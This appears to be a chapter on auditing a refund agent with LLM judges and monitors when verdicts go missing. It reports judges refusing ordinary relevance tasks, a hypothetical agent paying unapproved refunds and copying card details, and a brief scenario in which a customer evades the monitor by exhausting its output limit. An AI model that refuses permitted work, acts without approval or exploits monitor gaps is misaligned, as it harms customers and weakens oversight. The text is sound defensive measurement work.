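| Timeout | No reply, only an error and the time elapsed | A retry, with more time for long records |

Stop codes for refusals differ between providers. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for testing judges, lists "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A script that recognises only one provider's codes will report no refusals for the others. A judge can also decline in ordinary prose without a refusal code, and the parser will then treat the refusal as malformed output.

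Many malformed replies still contain a usable verdict. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a test in which a strict parser rejected 211 of 612 replies because the judge had put code-formatting marks around its JSON, a structured text format. The parser rejected 188 of 306 replies under a neutral criterion and 23 of 306 under a strict criterion, so an auditor who dropped the rejected replies would have kept 39% of the first set and 92% of the second.

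Other malformed replies contain an answer that the form did not allow. Several judges in *JudgeSense* answered "UNCLEAR" to questions that offered no such option, and the parser counted those replies as malformed. An auditor can avoid this by offering "the record does not settle it" as an answer. A judge that chooses it has given a verdict, and the run belongs with the undecidable ones.

Empty replies are harder to notice because the parser reports no error. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight judges looked for mistakes in code comments in five languages. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, one judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, returned blank fields in more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. If the refund auditor asks for a list of violations, a blank list will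 look like a clean run. The form should therefore require the judge to write "complied" or "violated" every time.

Truncation mostly affects judges that reason at length before they answer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, asked seven models to judge support conversations and lost 1,219 of 88,704 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 1,199 of these, almost always because it reached its output limit, which also covered its reasoning. It lost about 1% of its verdicts in one part of the study and 34% in the part with the tightest limit. Opus gave contradictory verdicts less often than most of the other models, but Han and Kim do not count this in its favor, partly because its missing replies were not random. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) describes a similar problem with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The study used a higher limit for that judge because software may otherwise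 log a parser failure when the judge has reached its output limit.

A timeout leaves the least evidence, because there is no reply to inspect. Failed runs tend to be long, and long records take longer to read, so timeouts may remove the runs an auditor most needs to judge.

Some runs never reach the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of credit during one task, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had processed 44 of 260 rows and Claude Opus 4.7 had processed 170. An auditor can find such runs by comparing the list of verdicts with the list of runs.

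Sending several runs in one request creates further risks. Han and Kim asked for twelve verdicts per request in one part of their study, so 57 failed requests left 684 verdicts missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues once received eight answers too few for a batch of fifty. They rejected the whole batch and sent it again, because every answer after a gap would otherwise have been matched to the wrong item. The auditor should have the judge repeat each run's ID beside its verdict.

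### When a judge declines to read the record

*JudgeSense* tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same instruction is worded differently. Each of its 880 items has two wordings, and Bellibatlu and colleagues tried them on 25 judges. They also repeated each wording unchanged to see how often a judge's verdict changes even when the wording doesn't. In one of the four tasks, the judge picks which of two passages from a collection of medical texts about COVID-19 is more relevant to a query.

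On that task Sonnet declined about a quarter of the calls. Opus declined 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Bellibatlu and colleagues sorted 1,000 of Sonnet's calls into 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Software that treated the refusals as malformed would have reported a formatting failure rate of 41.7%. Among the calls Sonnet attempted, the rate was 22.4%. Clearer formatting instructions might recover some of the 168 malformed replies but would do little about the 249 refusals.

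The benchmark counts a malformed reply as a disagreement, because the judge finished its answer, but excludes a refusal from the main score, because there is no judgment to compare with another. Counting "refused" as a third kind of verdict would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would then appear perfectly consistent.

If refusals are dropped, each judge is scored on a different set of items. Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared the judges on the 187 of 250 items that all of them had answered under both wordings, and no estimate moved by more than 0.008. As a second check, they propose a figure that counts every refused call as a disagreement, which is the harshest way to score refusals.

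A comparison on shared items can still mislead, because rewording can change whether a judge answers. Dropping refused items therefore selects the data by an effect of the rewording being tested. If one wording makes a judge refuse exactly the items on which it would have changed its verdict, the remaining items will make it look stable. For Sonnet on the relevance task, 130 pairs of calls had no known result, so its true agreement could lie anywhere between 48.6% and 74.6%.

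An auditor who compares two versions of an agent faces the same problem, with the change of version as the manipulation. Suppose both versions of the refund agent handle the same 100 requests and break the rule in the same 10. When the new version pays a suspicious refund, it copies the customer's card details into its notes, and the judge refuses records that contain card details. The judge therefore refuses 10 of the new version's records, including 8 of those with violations. If the auditor drops the refusals, the measured violation rate is 10% for the old version and 2.2% (2 in 90) for the new one, although both broke the rule equally often.

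Comparing versions only on items that have verdicts for both can make the comparison fairer, but both rates may still be wrong. Here, using the 90 requests with verdicts for both versions removes the false improvement but puts both rates at 2.2%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

### How much the missing verdicts can matter

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a judge's earlier answers in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each question came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. The history shifted the models' answers by about 5 percentage points on average. Temkit reports this as an effect size of −0.17, the average shift divided by the spread of the shifts.

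The parser could not find a yes or no in 5,965 of the 84,088 replies (7.1%). The share was 9.7% in new conversations, 7.4% after mostly yes answers, 7.0% after an even split and 6.3% after mostly no answers, and chance cannot explain the differences. Two models, Qwen3 30B (28.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.3%), produced most of the unreadable replies, often by hedging with phrases such as "This depends on".

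Temkit tested how much the unreadable replies could matter by recoding them in two extreme ways. Giving each one the answer that would shrink the effect most reduced it from −0.17 to −0.025, and giving each one the opposite answer increased it to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, because all the unreadable replies would have to shift the effect in the same direction. The effect is negative in both cases, but its size depends heavily on how the unreadable replies are coded.

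The parser also misread some of the replies it accepted. An earlier version checked for "no" before "yes" and had broader patterns for "no". When Temkit changed the parser to treat both answers equally, 1,643 replies changed from "no" to "yes", while only 325 went from unreadable to "yes". On the data available at the time, the effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17. A low rate of missing verdicts therefore doesn't show that the software read the others correctly, so the auditor should compare a sample of stored verdicts with the judge's full replies.

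Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, lost a similar share of verdicts, but the loss affected their results much less. They collected 52,500 judgments from seven models on whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, and 5.8% were unreadable. They tried counting the unreadable judgments as "match", counting them as "no match", and dropping them. The choice changed a judge's total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges.

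One reason is that most of the failures came from the weakest judge, a model with 1 billion parameters that gave unreadable output 23% of the time. Its total error rate was already 0.91 on the easier half of the test, where random guessing would give 1, so replacing some of its verdicts with a constant answer could hardly make it worse. Counting a missing verdict as "match" also raises false acceptances and lowers false rejections, and these changes partly cancel in the total. An auditor who cares mainly about missed violations would have to look at the false acceptance rate separately.

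Zhang and Martinez's check was also less strict than Temkit's. They gave all the missing verdicts the same value, while Temkit gave them opposite values in the two conditions being compared. Temkit measured a shift of 5 points with about 7% of the replies missing, so the missing replies could easily have affected the result. The refund auditor is in a similar position, since the 36 missing verdicts outnumber the 15 violations found so far.

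### Recovering the missing verdicts

The auditor should settle the parser and the retry rules before reading any verdicts, and then try the cheapest remedy first.

A retry suits timeouts, truncation and blank fields. Han and Kim retried each malformed reply once and then counted it as missing. Retries need a limit because a judge that gives no clear answer on a borderline run may eventually give one by chance, and the log would then show a firm verdict. Auditors should retry only when a verdict is missing, not when they dislike the one they got. Temkit's results are a good reason to start a new conversation for each attempt. The auditor should also change whatever caused the failure, for instance by raising the output limit. Many of the judges in *JudgeSense* gave almost identical answers to identical prompts, so repeating a request that a judge has refused will often produce another refusal.

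If the retry fails, a second judge can read the record. It can come from the same provider, since Haiku answered everything that Sonnet declined, but it has to apply the same standard as the first judge. In Han and Kim's study with Korean rubrics, Opus 5.5 agreed closely with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much less with GPT-5.4 nano (0.47). Filling the gaps in Opus's verdicts with GPT-5.4 nano's would have mixed two standards in one dataset. The auditor can check whether two judges apply the same standard by giving the second a sample of runs that the first has already decided, including some violations.

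More verdicts from the same judge add little, because a judge that gets a record wrong once tends to get it wrong again. On the easier part of their test, Zhang and Martinez found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

People should read the runs that have no verdict. If there are too many, the auditor should draw a random sample of them, because reviewers who choose for themselves will probably pick the short or interesting ones. Even a modest sample can make the estimated violation rate much more accurate. Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct answers for 10% of their items, and where the judge was better than chance, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose those items to include correct and incorrect responses in the right proportions, which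 an auditor can't do in advance, so a random sample would reduce the error less. The labels also didn't help classify the items nobody had checked, so a sample can correct the overall violation rate but leaves the unread runs undecided.

In the refund audit, suppose one retry recovers 22 of the 36 missing verdicts, a second judge supplies 10 and a person reads the last 4. Three of the 36 runs turn out to have broken the rule, which brings the total to the 18 violations in the auditor's table. The violation rate rises from 1.7% (15 of 864) to 2.0% (18 of 900). Of the runs that first lacked a verdict, 8.3% broke the rule, almost five times the rate among the rest.

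If a run still has no verdict, the auditor should store "no verdict" as a separate value. Entering a zero would count the run as clean, and many statistics programs skip blank cells when they calculate an average. The auditor should also record the type of failure, the raw reply, the stop code, the number of attempts, and the versions of the judge and its instructions. "No verdict" must also stay separate from "undecidable", because a better judge may resolve a missing verdict, while an undecidable run calls for better records.

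### What a live monitor should do

A live monitor has less time to recover. When it returns no verdict on a proposed payment, the software must still do something with the payment. It can let the step pass, hold it until a person decides, or let it pass and have someone review it later. (It could also reuse the monitor's last score, which can hide drift.)

Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 steps a day and the monitor gives no verdict on 200 of them (2%), even after a retry. Suppose also that 4 of the 200 break a rule and that a reviewer needs five minutes for each step.

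| Response | The 4 violations | Reviewers' time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the step pass | All go ahead, and nobody learns of them | None | None |
| Hold the step | A reviewer can stop all four | About 17 hours a day, on call | All 200 steps wait |
| Pass, then review | All go ahead, and a reviewer can undo some | About 17 hours a day, at any time | None |

Letting every step without a verdict pass takes little work and keeps customers happy, but a customer who discovers that a very long message exhausts the monitor's output limit can avoid the check on their own refund. Holding every such step for review prevents this, though the same customer can then fill the reviewers' queue. If the monitor fails completely for an hour, reviewers also face a backlog of about 417 steps, which is 35 hours of work.

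Few shops would need to treat all steps alike. The *AgentAbstain* benchmark separates tools that look things up from tools that change something, and that distinction works here too. Suppose 8,500 of the daily steps only read information, 1,000 make changes that the shop can reverse, and 500 are payments or other steps that it can't take back. If the monitor fails equally often on each kind, the 200 steps consist of 170 that only read information, 20 that the shop can reverse and 10 that it can't.

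The shop can then hold the 10 irreversible steps, which take a reviewer 50 minutes a day. It can let the 20 reversible changes and 170 lookups pass, then review all the changes the next morning along with a random 17 of the lookups. Review takes just under four hours a day in total. During an hour-long breakdown, only about 21 steps would wait. But if a lookup tool can read customers' private records, the shop should treat its use as irreversible, because nobody can undo a leak.

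A hold needs a time limit and a default outcome. If no reviewer answers in time, the software should reject an irreversible step and tell the agent why, so that the agent can inform the customer. The log should record how long the hold lasted and what the agent did while it waited, since an agent that cannot make one payment may try another.

If a step goes ahead, the log should record it as "passed without a verdict", not "passed". A reviewer's later decision belongs in a separate field with its own timestamp. If it overwrites the original entry, an auditor will conclude that the monitor approved the step before the agent took it.

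The shop should also track the failure rate for each kind of step, because a 2% average can hide a serious weakness. If the 200 steps include 100 of the 500 irreversible ones, the monitor is failing on a fifth of the steps that matter most. Holding those 100 would take more than eight hours of reviewers' time a day, so the shop would do better to repair the monitor.

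## Estimating a violation rate from incomplete records

Week 1 of the refund agent ends with 60 runs whose verdict is "unknown", 30 because of crashes and 30 because of gaps. The shop still wants one violation rate for all 1,000 runs. Let m be the share of runs with an unknown verdict, p_obs the violation rate among the other runs, and p_mis the rate among the unknown ones. The overall rate p is a weighted average of the two:

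p = (1 − m) × p_obs + m × p_mis

In week 1, m is 6% and p_obs is 18 in 940, or 1.9%, so

p = 1.8% + 0.06 × p_mis

Every number here except p_mis comes from the log. Anyone who reports a violation rate has therefore assumed a value for p_mis, measured it, or allowed for every value it could take.

### From single figures to worst-case bounds

If the auditor marks the 60 damaged runs as compliant, p_mis is assumed to be 0 and the violation rate is 1.8%. If the auditor drops them, the rate is 1.9%, which is right for the whole week only if p_mis equals p_obs. Dropping the runs therefore relies on an assumption as definite as marking them compliant does, even though it adds no invented data. The two rates are close because both methods assume few violations among the damaged runs, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

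Worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed for problems of this kind, let p_mis be anything from 0% to 100%:

lowest rate = (1 − m) × p_obs

highest rate = (1 − m) × p_obs + m

For week 1 the bounds run from 1.8%, if none of the 60 runs broke the rule, to 7.8%, if all of them did. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) restates Manski's result for customer ratings and shows that nobody can narrow such bounds without more information or further assumptions. Their width equals m, so collecting more runs with the same faulty logger does not narrow them. To get a range one percentage point wide, the shop could lose at most 10 records in every 1,000.

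| Treatment of the runs | Unknown verdicts | What it assumes about them | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark damaged runs as compliant | 60 | None broke the rule | 1.8% |
| Drop damaged runs | 60 | 1.9% broke the rule | 1.9% |
| Worst-case bounds | 60 | Any number broke the rule | 1.8% to 7.8% |
| Worst-case bounds, with refusals wrongly treated as unknown | 100 | Any number broke the rule | 1.8% to 11.8% |

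In the last row, a script mislabels the 40 refusals as "no data", which raises the upper end of the estimated range by four percentage points.

These bounds describe the 1,000 runs of week 1. If the auditor wants to estimate the agent's rate over many weeks of similar requests, chance variation widens the range further. The combined range runs from 1.1%, the lower end of the 95% interval for 18 violations in 1,000 runs, to 9.6%, the upper end of the interval for 78 violations.

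### Bounds in studies of language models

Several studies from 2026 apply bounds of this kind when a language model fails to answer, as Temkit did with unreadable replies. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models shift their political answers towards the user's views. It used a five-point scale to compare a model's answers to users described as liberal with its answers to users described as conservative.

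Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of these prompts at the first attempt, and more often for conservative users (25.5%) than for liberal ones (16.2%). After retries, the answers it had given showed a gap of 0.615 points between the two groups. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues filled in the answers still missing with their most and least favourable values, the gap could lie anywhere from −0.045 to 1.146. Without an assumption about the missing answers, the data do not quite rule out a gap of zero. Llama 4 Scout also left some questions unanswered, but its gap of 1.121 had a range of 0.769 to 1.427, which is entirely positive. GPT-6 Luna answered almost everything, and its range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

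The range for the difference between two groups' violation rates widens quickly as answers go missing, because the missing answers could all be violations in one group and all be non-violations in the other. If the groups have missing shares m₁ and m₂, the range is m₁ + m₂ wide.

The extreme values for Haiku are unlikely. Its gap was 0.551 when the researchers coded every missing answer as neutral, and 0.579 when they compared only cases where the model answered for both kinds of user. They concluded that the effect is probably real but its direction isn't guaranteed, which seems fair. They left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts.

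*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applied bounds to many results at once. It tests whether models can stand in for people in surveys, including whether a model predicts a person's answers better when it has more information about that person. In 117 of the 270 comparisons on that question, the ordinary 95% interval excluded zero, so there was a clear difference.

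Those intervals used only questions that the model had answered under both conditions. As a check, Chidichimo and colleagues restored all the questions and let the prediction error for each missing answer take any value from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as wrong as possible). They also resampled the people in the study 500 times, then took a low percentile of the lower bound and a high percentile of the upper bound. The new intervals for 15 of the 117 clear differences included zero.

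The main improvements held up after accounting for both missing answers and sampling error, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash with summaries of what people had written about themselves. One result that did not hold up was that Mistral Small predicted worse with a fuller profile. Missing answers alone would not have overturned it, since the bounds without resampling stayed above zero. An auditor who checks each source of uncertainty separately could therefore miss that the two together overturn a result.

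The bounds in this study also leave out 82 of the 512 participants, whom the researchers had excluded because the summaries of their profiles failed a check. Bounds on missing answers cover only the people who remain. The refund auditor's bounds likewise cover only runs on the list, which is another reason to take the list from the request queue.

### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A manager given the range 1.8% to 7.8% may object that it's useless and that nobody believes all 60 damaged runs broke the rule. Chen and colleagues concede that bounds can be wide when many outcomes are missing.

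How much this uncertainty matters depends on the violation rate the shop will tolerate. If the limit is 10% of runs, week 1 passes whatever happened in the damaged runs, and if it is 1.5%, week 1 fails. A limit of 3% lies inside the range, so the log cannot show whether the agent met it, and a manager given only the 1.9% figure would not know that. The width of the range also measures how much uncertainty the shop's faulty logging causes.

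The objection is stronger when the range contains every limit anyone would consider. An auditor then needs more information, which can come from outside the damaged log. Chen and colleagues study services in which many customers leave no rating but the company has kept the conversation. They use a language model to turn each conversation into a rough measurement, such as a satisfaction score. In experiments with real customer-service dialogues and partly simulated data, these measurements narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

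The measurement may be inaccurate, because the method compares it with the true outcome wherever that is known. Suppose the shop's chat system kept the customer's messages for all 1,000 runs. A language model reads only those messages and flags runs in which the refund seems to have arrived too fast for anyone to have approved it. It flags 12 of the 18 known violations (67%) and 46 of the 922 compliant runs (5%). Among the 60 damaged runs it flags 5, or 8.3%. If flags work the same way in damaged runs as in the others, then

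8.3% = 67% × p_mis + 5% × (1 − p_mis)

The solution is p_mis = 5.4%, or about three violations, which puts the week's rate at 2.1%. The method gives a single number because a run has only two outcomes. If there are more outcomes than the measurement can distinguish, such as five levels of satisfaction measured by a yes-or-no flag, the method only narrows the range.

Instead of the worst case, the method assumes that among runs with the same true verdict, flagged runs lose their logs as often as unflagged ones. This would fail if impatient customers both mentioned the speed of their refunds and sent so many messages that the agent crashed. The researchers could check the assumption because they had the ratings, but the refund auditor has no verdicts for the damaged runs. The group is also so small that a few flags change the estimate considerably. With three flags instead of five, p_mis would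 be zero, and with eight it would be about 14%.

### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting uses runs with known verdicts to stand in for similar runs without them. Suppose the request queue kept the amount of every request in week 1, and runs with large requests lost their records more often:

| Amount requested | All runs | Runs with known verdicts | Violations | Share known | Weight |
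|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to $500 | 800 | 780 | 10 | 97.5% | 1.026 |
| Above $500 | 200 | 160 | 8 | 80% | 1.25 |

The auditor first estimates π, the probability that a run of each kind has a known verdict. Each run with a known verdict then receives the weight 1/π, so a large request counts as 1.25 runs, itself plus a quarter of a similar run that is missing. Finally, the auditor adds up the weights of the runs that broke the rule and divides by the number of all runs, N:

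estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/π(Xᵢ), over runs with known verdicts

Yᵢ is 1 if run i broke the rule and 0 otherwise, and Xᵢ is what the auditor knows about every run, here the amount. The sum is 10 × 1.026 + 8 × 1.25 = 20.3, so the estimated rate is 2.0%. The implied p_mis is 3.8%, twice the rate among runs with known verdicts. It is higher because 40 of the 60 damaged runs involved large requests, and the agent broke the rule more often on large requests. With many variables instead of one, the auditor would estimate π with a regression.

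Weighting requires the data to be missing at random (MAR), which here means that among requests of similar size, runs with a violation lose their records no more often than other runs. Every kind of run must also have some chance of a known verdict, a condition called positivity. If a server lost all its logs, none of its runs would remain to represent the missing ones. If it kept 2 logs out of 100, each would count as 50 runs, and a single violation could dominate the estimate.

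Positivity can fail even when little data is missing overall. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to choose between two defensible options in 225 short scenarios, repeating each one at least 30 times. Only 1.8% of the English answers were missing. But in 38 cases a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 attempts, and these cases account for about 43% of the missing answers. Weighting could not recover what those models would have chosen in those scenarios.

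If the data are missing not at random (MNAR), weighting gives a wrong estimate with no sign of the error. Suppose unapproved payments caused all 30 crashes. The week then had at least 48 violations, a rate of at least 4.8%, but the weighted estimate would still be 2.0% because the calculation uses no data from inside the damaged runs.

### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed in the 1970s and 1980s, fills in the missing verdicts several times to show how uncertain they are.

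1. Fit a model on the runs with known verdicts that predicts the chance of a violation from the amount, the date and anything else known about every run.
2. Draw one plausible version of that model at random, because 18 violations are too few to determine it exactly.
3. Use this version to calculate each damaged run's chance of a violation, and draw a verdict at random with that chance.
4. Calculate the violation rate across all 1,000 runs.
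5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and average the results.

Five rounds might put 2, 1, 4, 2 and 3 violations among the damaged runs. The rates are then 2.0%, 1.9%, 2.2%, 2.0% and 2.1%, with an average of 2.0%. The variance of that average is

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where M is the number of rounds, W is the average sampling variance within a round, and B is the variance between rounds. In this example, the standard error (the square root of T) is 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.45 if the auditor ignored the differences between rounds.

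The random draws in step 3 are essential. If the auditor instead gave every damaged run its most likely verdict, all 60 would count as compliant, because no run has a predicted chance of a violation near 50%. The estimate would again be 1.8%, the same as if the auditor had marked the runs compliant by hand. Didenko and colleagues left missing answers out of their main analysis and, as a check, filled them in with the most common answer to the same question. This check is sensible for a question that divides opinion, but for a rare violation it always gives the lowest possible rate.

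Multiple imputation is more convenient than weighting when different runs are missing different fields, for example the amount in one and the approval in another. It usually relies on the same MAR assumption and fails in the same way. If unapproved payments caused the crashes, the model would still predict that a few percent of the crashed runs broke the rule, because it was fitted to runs that did not crash. The variance formula would not include this error, because it covers chance differences between sets of filled-in verdicts and assumes that damaged runs resemble the others.

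### A test against known answers

An auditor cannot check these methods on verdicts that nobody has, but researchers can hide answers they do have and see whether a method recovers the right average. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, did this for surveys in which a company invites customers and only some reply. They combined weighting with a prediction model in a method called augmented inverse probability weighting:

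estimate = (1/N) × Σ [μ(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − μ(Xᵢ))]

Here μ(Xᵢ) is the predicted outcome for unit i, and Rᵢ is 1 if the true outcome is known and 0 if not. The method starts with a prediction for every unit, then corrects the total using the weighted prediction errors for units with known outcomes.

In the refund example, suppose a poor model predicts violations in 1% of small requests and 3% of large ones. Its predictions add up to 14 violations, or 1.4%. Among runs with known verdicts, its predictions add up to 7.8 violations in small requests and 4.8 in large ones, but the actual counts are 10 and 8. Weighting these errors gives 2.2 × 1.026 + 3.2 × 1.25, or about 6.3, and adding that to 14 brings the estimate back to 20.3 violations. If the predictions are right, the errors average out to zero and the weights hardly matter. The estimate can be accurate as long as either the prediction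 model or the model behind the weights is right, provided the data are MAR.

Tigre and Souto first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the true average and could make either model wrong on purpose. They counted how often a 95% interval contained the true average.

| Why outcomes are missing | Model of who replies | Model of outcomes | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
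| MAR | Right | Right | 95.1% |
| MAR | Right | Wrong | 99.9% |
| MAR | Wrong | Right | 92.6% |
| MAR | Wrong | Wrong | 81.3% |
| MNAR | Right | Right | 0.0% |

When one model was wrong, the average estimate stayed close to the truth, but the intervals were too wide or too narrow. When both were wrong, nearly one interval in five missed the truth. In the last row, whether people replied depended on the answers that were missing, and none of the 1,000 intervals contained the truth.

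They then repeated the test with real survey answers, hiding some of them according to rules they had chosen. When the rules satisfied MAR, 95% to 97% of the intervals contained the true average, compared with only 0% to 4% when the chance of hiding an answer depended on the answer itself. In that second case, estimates of the share of products people said they would buy were off by just 1.8 percentage points on average, yet about 96% of the intervals missed the true share because the large sample made them narrow. An auditor with many thousands of runs could likewise report a very precise violation rate that is wrong.

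Tigre and Souto advise a company to correct an estimate only if it knows everyone it invited and has good reason to believe the data are missing at random (MAR). Otherwise, they say, it should collect better data or give up on the estimate. An auditor who can't meet those conditions can still calculate worst-case bounds, because a violation rate must lie between 0% and 100%.

### Delta adjustment and tipping points

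Between assuming MAR and assuming the worst, the auditor can ask how much more often the damaged runs would have to break the rule before the conclusion changed. Delta adjustment starts from an estimate that assumes MAR and makes the missing cases worse by a chosen amount, delta (δ). Statisticians often apply it to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%:

log[p_mis/(1 − p_mis)] = log[p_obs/(1 − p_obs)] + δ

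For a rare violation, it is easier to multiply the observed rate by a factor k, so that p_mis = k × p_obs. An auditor who uses multiple imputation makes the same adjustment in step 3, before the random draw.

| k | Violations among the 60 damaged runs | Violation rate for the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 2.9% |

A tipping-point analysis calculates how high the violation rate in the damaged runs would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the shop's limit is 3%, or 30 violations in week 1. The log already contains 18, so the limit would be reached if 12 of the 60 damaged runs had violations. That rate, 20%, is about ten times the observed one.

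Someone then has to judge whether 20% is plausible, and the size of the multiple can mislead. The weighted estimate already put p_mis at 3.8%, because many damaged runs involved large requests, and 20% is only about five times that. The auditor should therefore report the rate itself and compare it with whatever evidence exists. For example, 8.3% of the 36 runs on which the judge at first returned no verdict turned out to be violations. If the damaged runs had the same violation rate, they would contain 5 violations and the week's overall rate would be 2.3%. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the 36 runs lacked a verdict for other reasons.

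The auditor can also vary the assumption separately for each cause. If runs with gaps break the rule as often as runs with known verdicts, the expected number of violations among them is about 0.5, and the crashed runs would need a violation rate of about 38% to reach the limit. That rate would be hard to believe if a power cut caused the crashes, but easy to believe if most of them came just after a call to the payment tool. Checking the server's error messages may therefore be more useful than building a more elaborate model.

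The tipping point changes if the limit applies to the agent's underlying rate. Suppose the shop wants the whole 95% interval to lie below 3%. With 18 violations in 1,000 runs, the interval ends at 2.8%, but with 20 it ends at 3.1%. Two violations among the damaged runs would therefore change the conclusion. The weighted estimate alone puts 2.3 violations in those runs, so the shop could not claim with confidence that the agent meets the limit.

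### Following up a random sample of the missing

All these methods leave p_mis to judgment. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed measuring it, in a paper on postal surveys. These surveys were cheap but many people did not reply, while interviews got more answers at a higher cost. They suggested posting the questionnaire to everyone, then interviewing a random sample of those who had not replied to represent all the non-respondents.

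The refund auditor's routine checks left 60 runs undecided, but slower ones may still settle them. The payment provider may be able to search its archive, supervisors can look through their own phone and chat records, and an engineer may recover entries from a crashed server's disk. If each run takes an hour, checking all 60 would take 60 hours. The auditor draws 30 at random instead, settles every one and finds 1 violation. That suggests 2 among all 60, so the week's estimate is

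(18 + 60 × 1/30) / 1,000 = 2.0%

A standard 95% interval for 1 violation in 30 runs is about 0.1% to 17%, which gives a rough interval of 1.8% to 2.8% for the week. This weekly interval is slightly too wide, because the auditor has checked half of the damaged runs and only the other 30 are uncertain. An exact calculation gives 1.9% to 2.6%.

The auditor can also use the follow-up to answer the question that the tipping-point analysis left open. If 12 of the 60 runs had broken the rule, a random half would contain one violation or none only about once in 800 draws, so the auditor can be confident that week 1 stayed under the 3% limit. The agent's underlying rate is less certain, because an agent with a rate slightly above 3% could still produce 20 violations in 1,000 runs. The auditor would need more weeks of data to resolve this.

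When a second source exists, a follow-up on a random sample of the runs with incomplete logs is better than modelling because it works whatever caused the logs to fail. Even if every violation crashed the agent, a random sample of the crashed runs would contain about the same proportion of violations as all the crashed runs. Weighting and imputation assume that records are missing at random (MAR), which no test of the log can confirm, whereas in a follow-up the auditor ensures randomness by drawing the sample at random. Checking more runs also reduces the follow-up's remaining error, but logging more runs does not reduce the error from a false MAR assumption.

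A small follow-up can settle a decision if it covers enough runs. If the auditor checked 10 of the 60 runs and found no violations, the upper end of the interval would still be 3.5%. Checking 15 without finding any would lower it to 2.9%.

The auditor must draw the sample at random, not take the runs that are easiest to recover. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report a follow-up that covers only the easier cases, prompts that Claude Haiku 5.5 declined at first but answered on a second attempt. Among those answers, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 0.472, compared with 0.615 in the main result. This is evidence that the effect also exists among prompts the model at first declined. But it provides little evidence about the prompts that Haiku declined every time, which may be the ones where its behaviour differs most.

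The auditor must also settle nearly every run in the sample. If 5 of the 30 cannot be recovered and the other 25 contain 1 violation, the sample has between 1 and 6 violations, which suggests between 2 and 12 among all 60 runs. The week's estimate becomes a range of 2.0% to 3.0%, before any allowance for chance, and its upper end is back at the shop's limit. Spending more time on those five runs would therefore help more than checking another five easy ones.

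The second source can also have gaps, so the auditor should first test it on runs with known verdicts, including some of the 18 violations. If no source outside the log can show whether the damaged runs contain violations, the auditor has to rely on the worst-case bounds and the tipping point.

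## How marking gaps as harmless hides drift

In week 1, marking the refund agent's 60 damaged runs as compliant gave a violation rate of 1.8%, while a follow-up on half of them suggested 2.0%. An error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters in a single week, but the shop repeats the audit every week to see whether the agent's conduct is drifting, and that comparison requires the error to stay about the same size. If a growing share of the violations occurs in damaged runs, the error grows as violations increase, and the measured rate can stay flat while the true rate rises.

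Let p_t be the true violation rate in week t, and g_t the probability that a run with a violation loses the part of its record that would prove it. Benign imputation, which fills in every missing verdict as "no violation", counts only the violations that the log captured. It therefore reports

reported rate = p_t × (1 − g_t)

Compliant runs that lose their records don't change this figure, because the auditor counts them as "no violation" either way.

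If g_t is the same every week, the reported rate is a fixed fraction of the true one. It still rises when the true rate rises, but by fewer percentage points, so the auditor notices later. Suppose the true rate climbs from 2.0% to 8.0% over eight weeks in roughly equal steps, and half of all violations go unrecorded. The reported rate then climbs from 1.0% to 4.0%, passing the shop's 3% limit in week 6, three weeks after the true rate does. For rare violations, the auditor also needs about 1/(1 − g) times as many runs to detect the same change with the same confidence (here, twice as many).

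*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) gives an example of this milder damage. The study looks for signs that attacks on different agents belong to one campaign. Deleting logged tool events at random gradually weakened the signal on its main dataset but did not make it collapse.

The trend disappears if the violation rate rises and the share of violations that the log captures, 1 − g_t, falls by the same factor. For example, if violations double and the captured share halves, the reported rate doesn't change. If the captured share falls faster, the agent appears to improve.

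Exact cancellation doesn't require a coincidence if the agent has two ways of breaking the rule. Suppose that about 18 times a week it pays before the supervisor has answered, and the log records this. A new fault then makes it pay without requesting approval, and the blank approval number crashes the agent before the log is saved. As the new fault spreads, violations increase but the recorded number stays at about 18.

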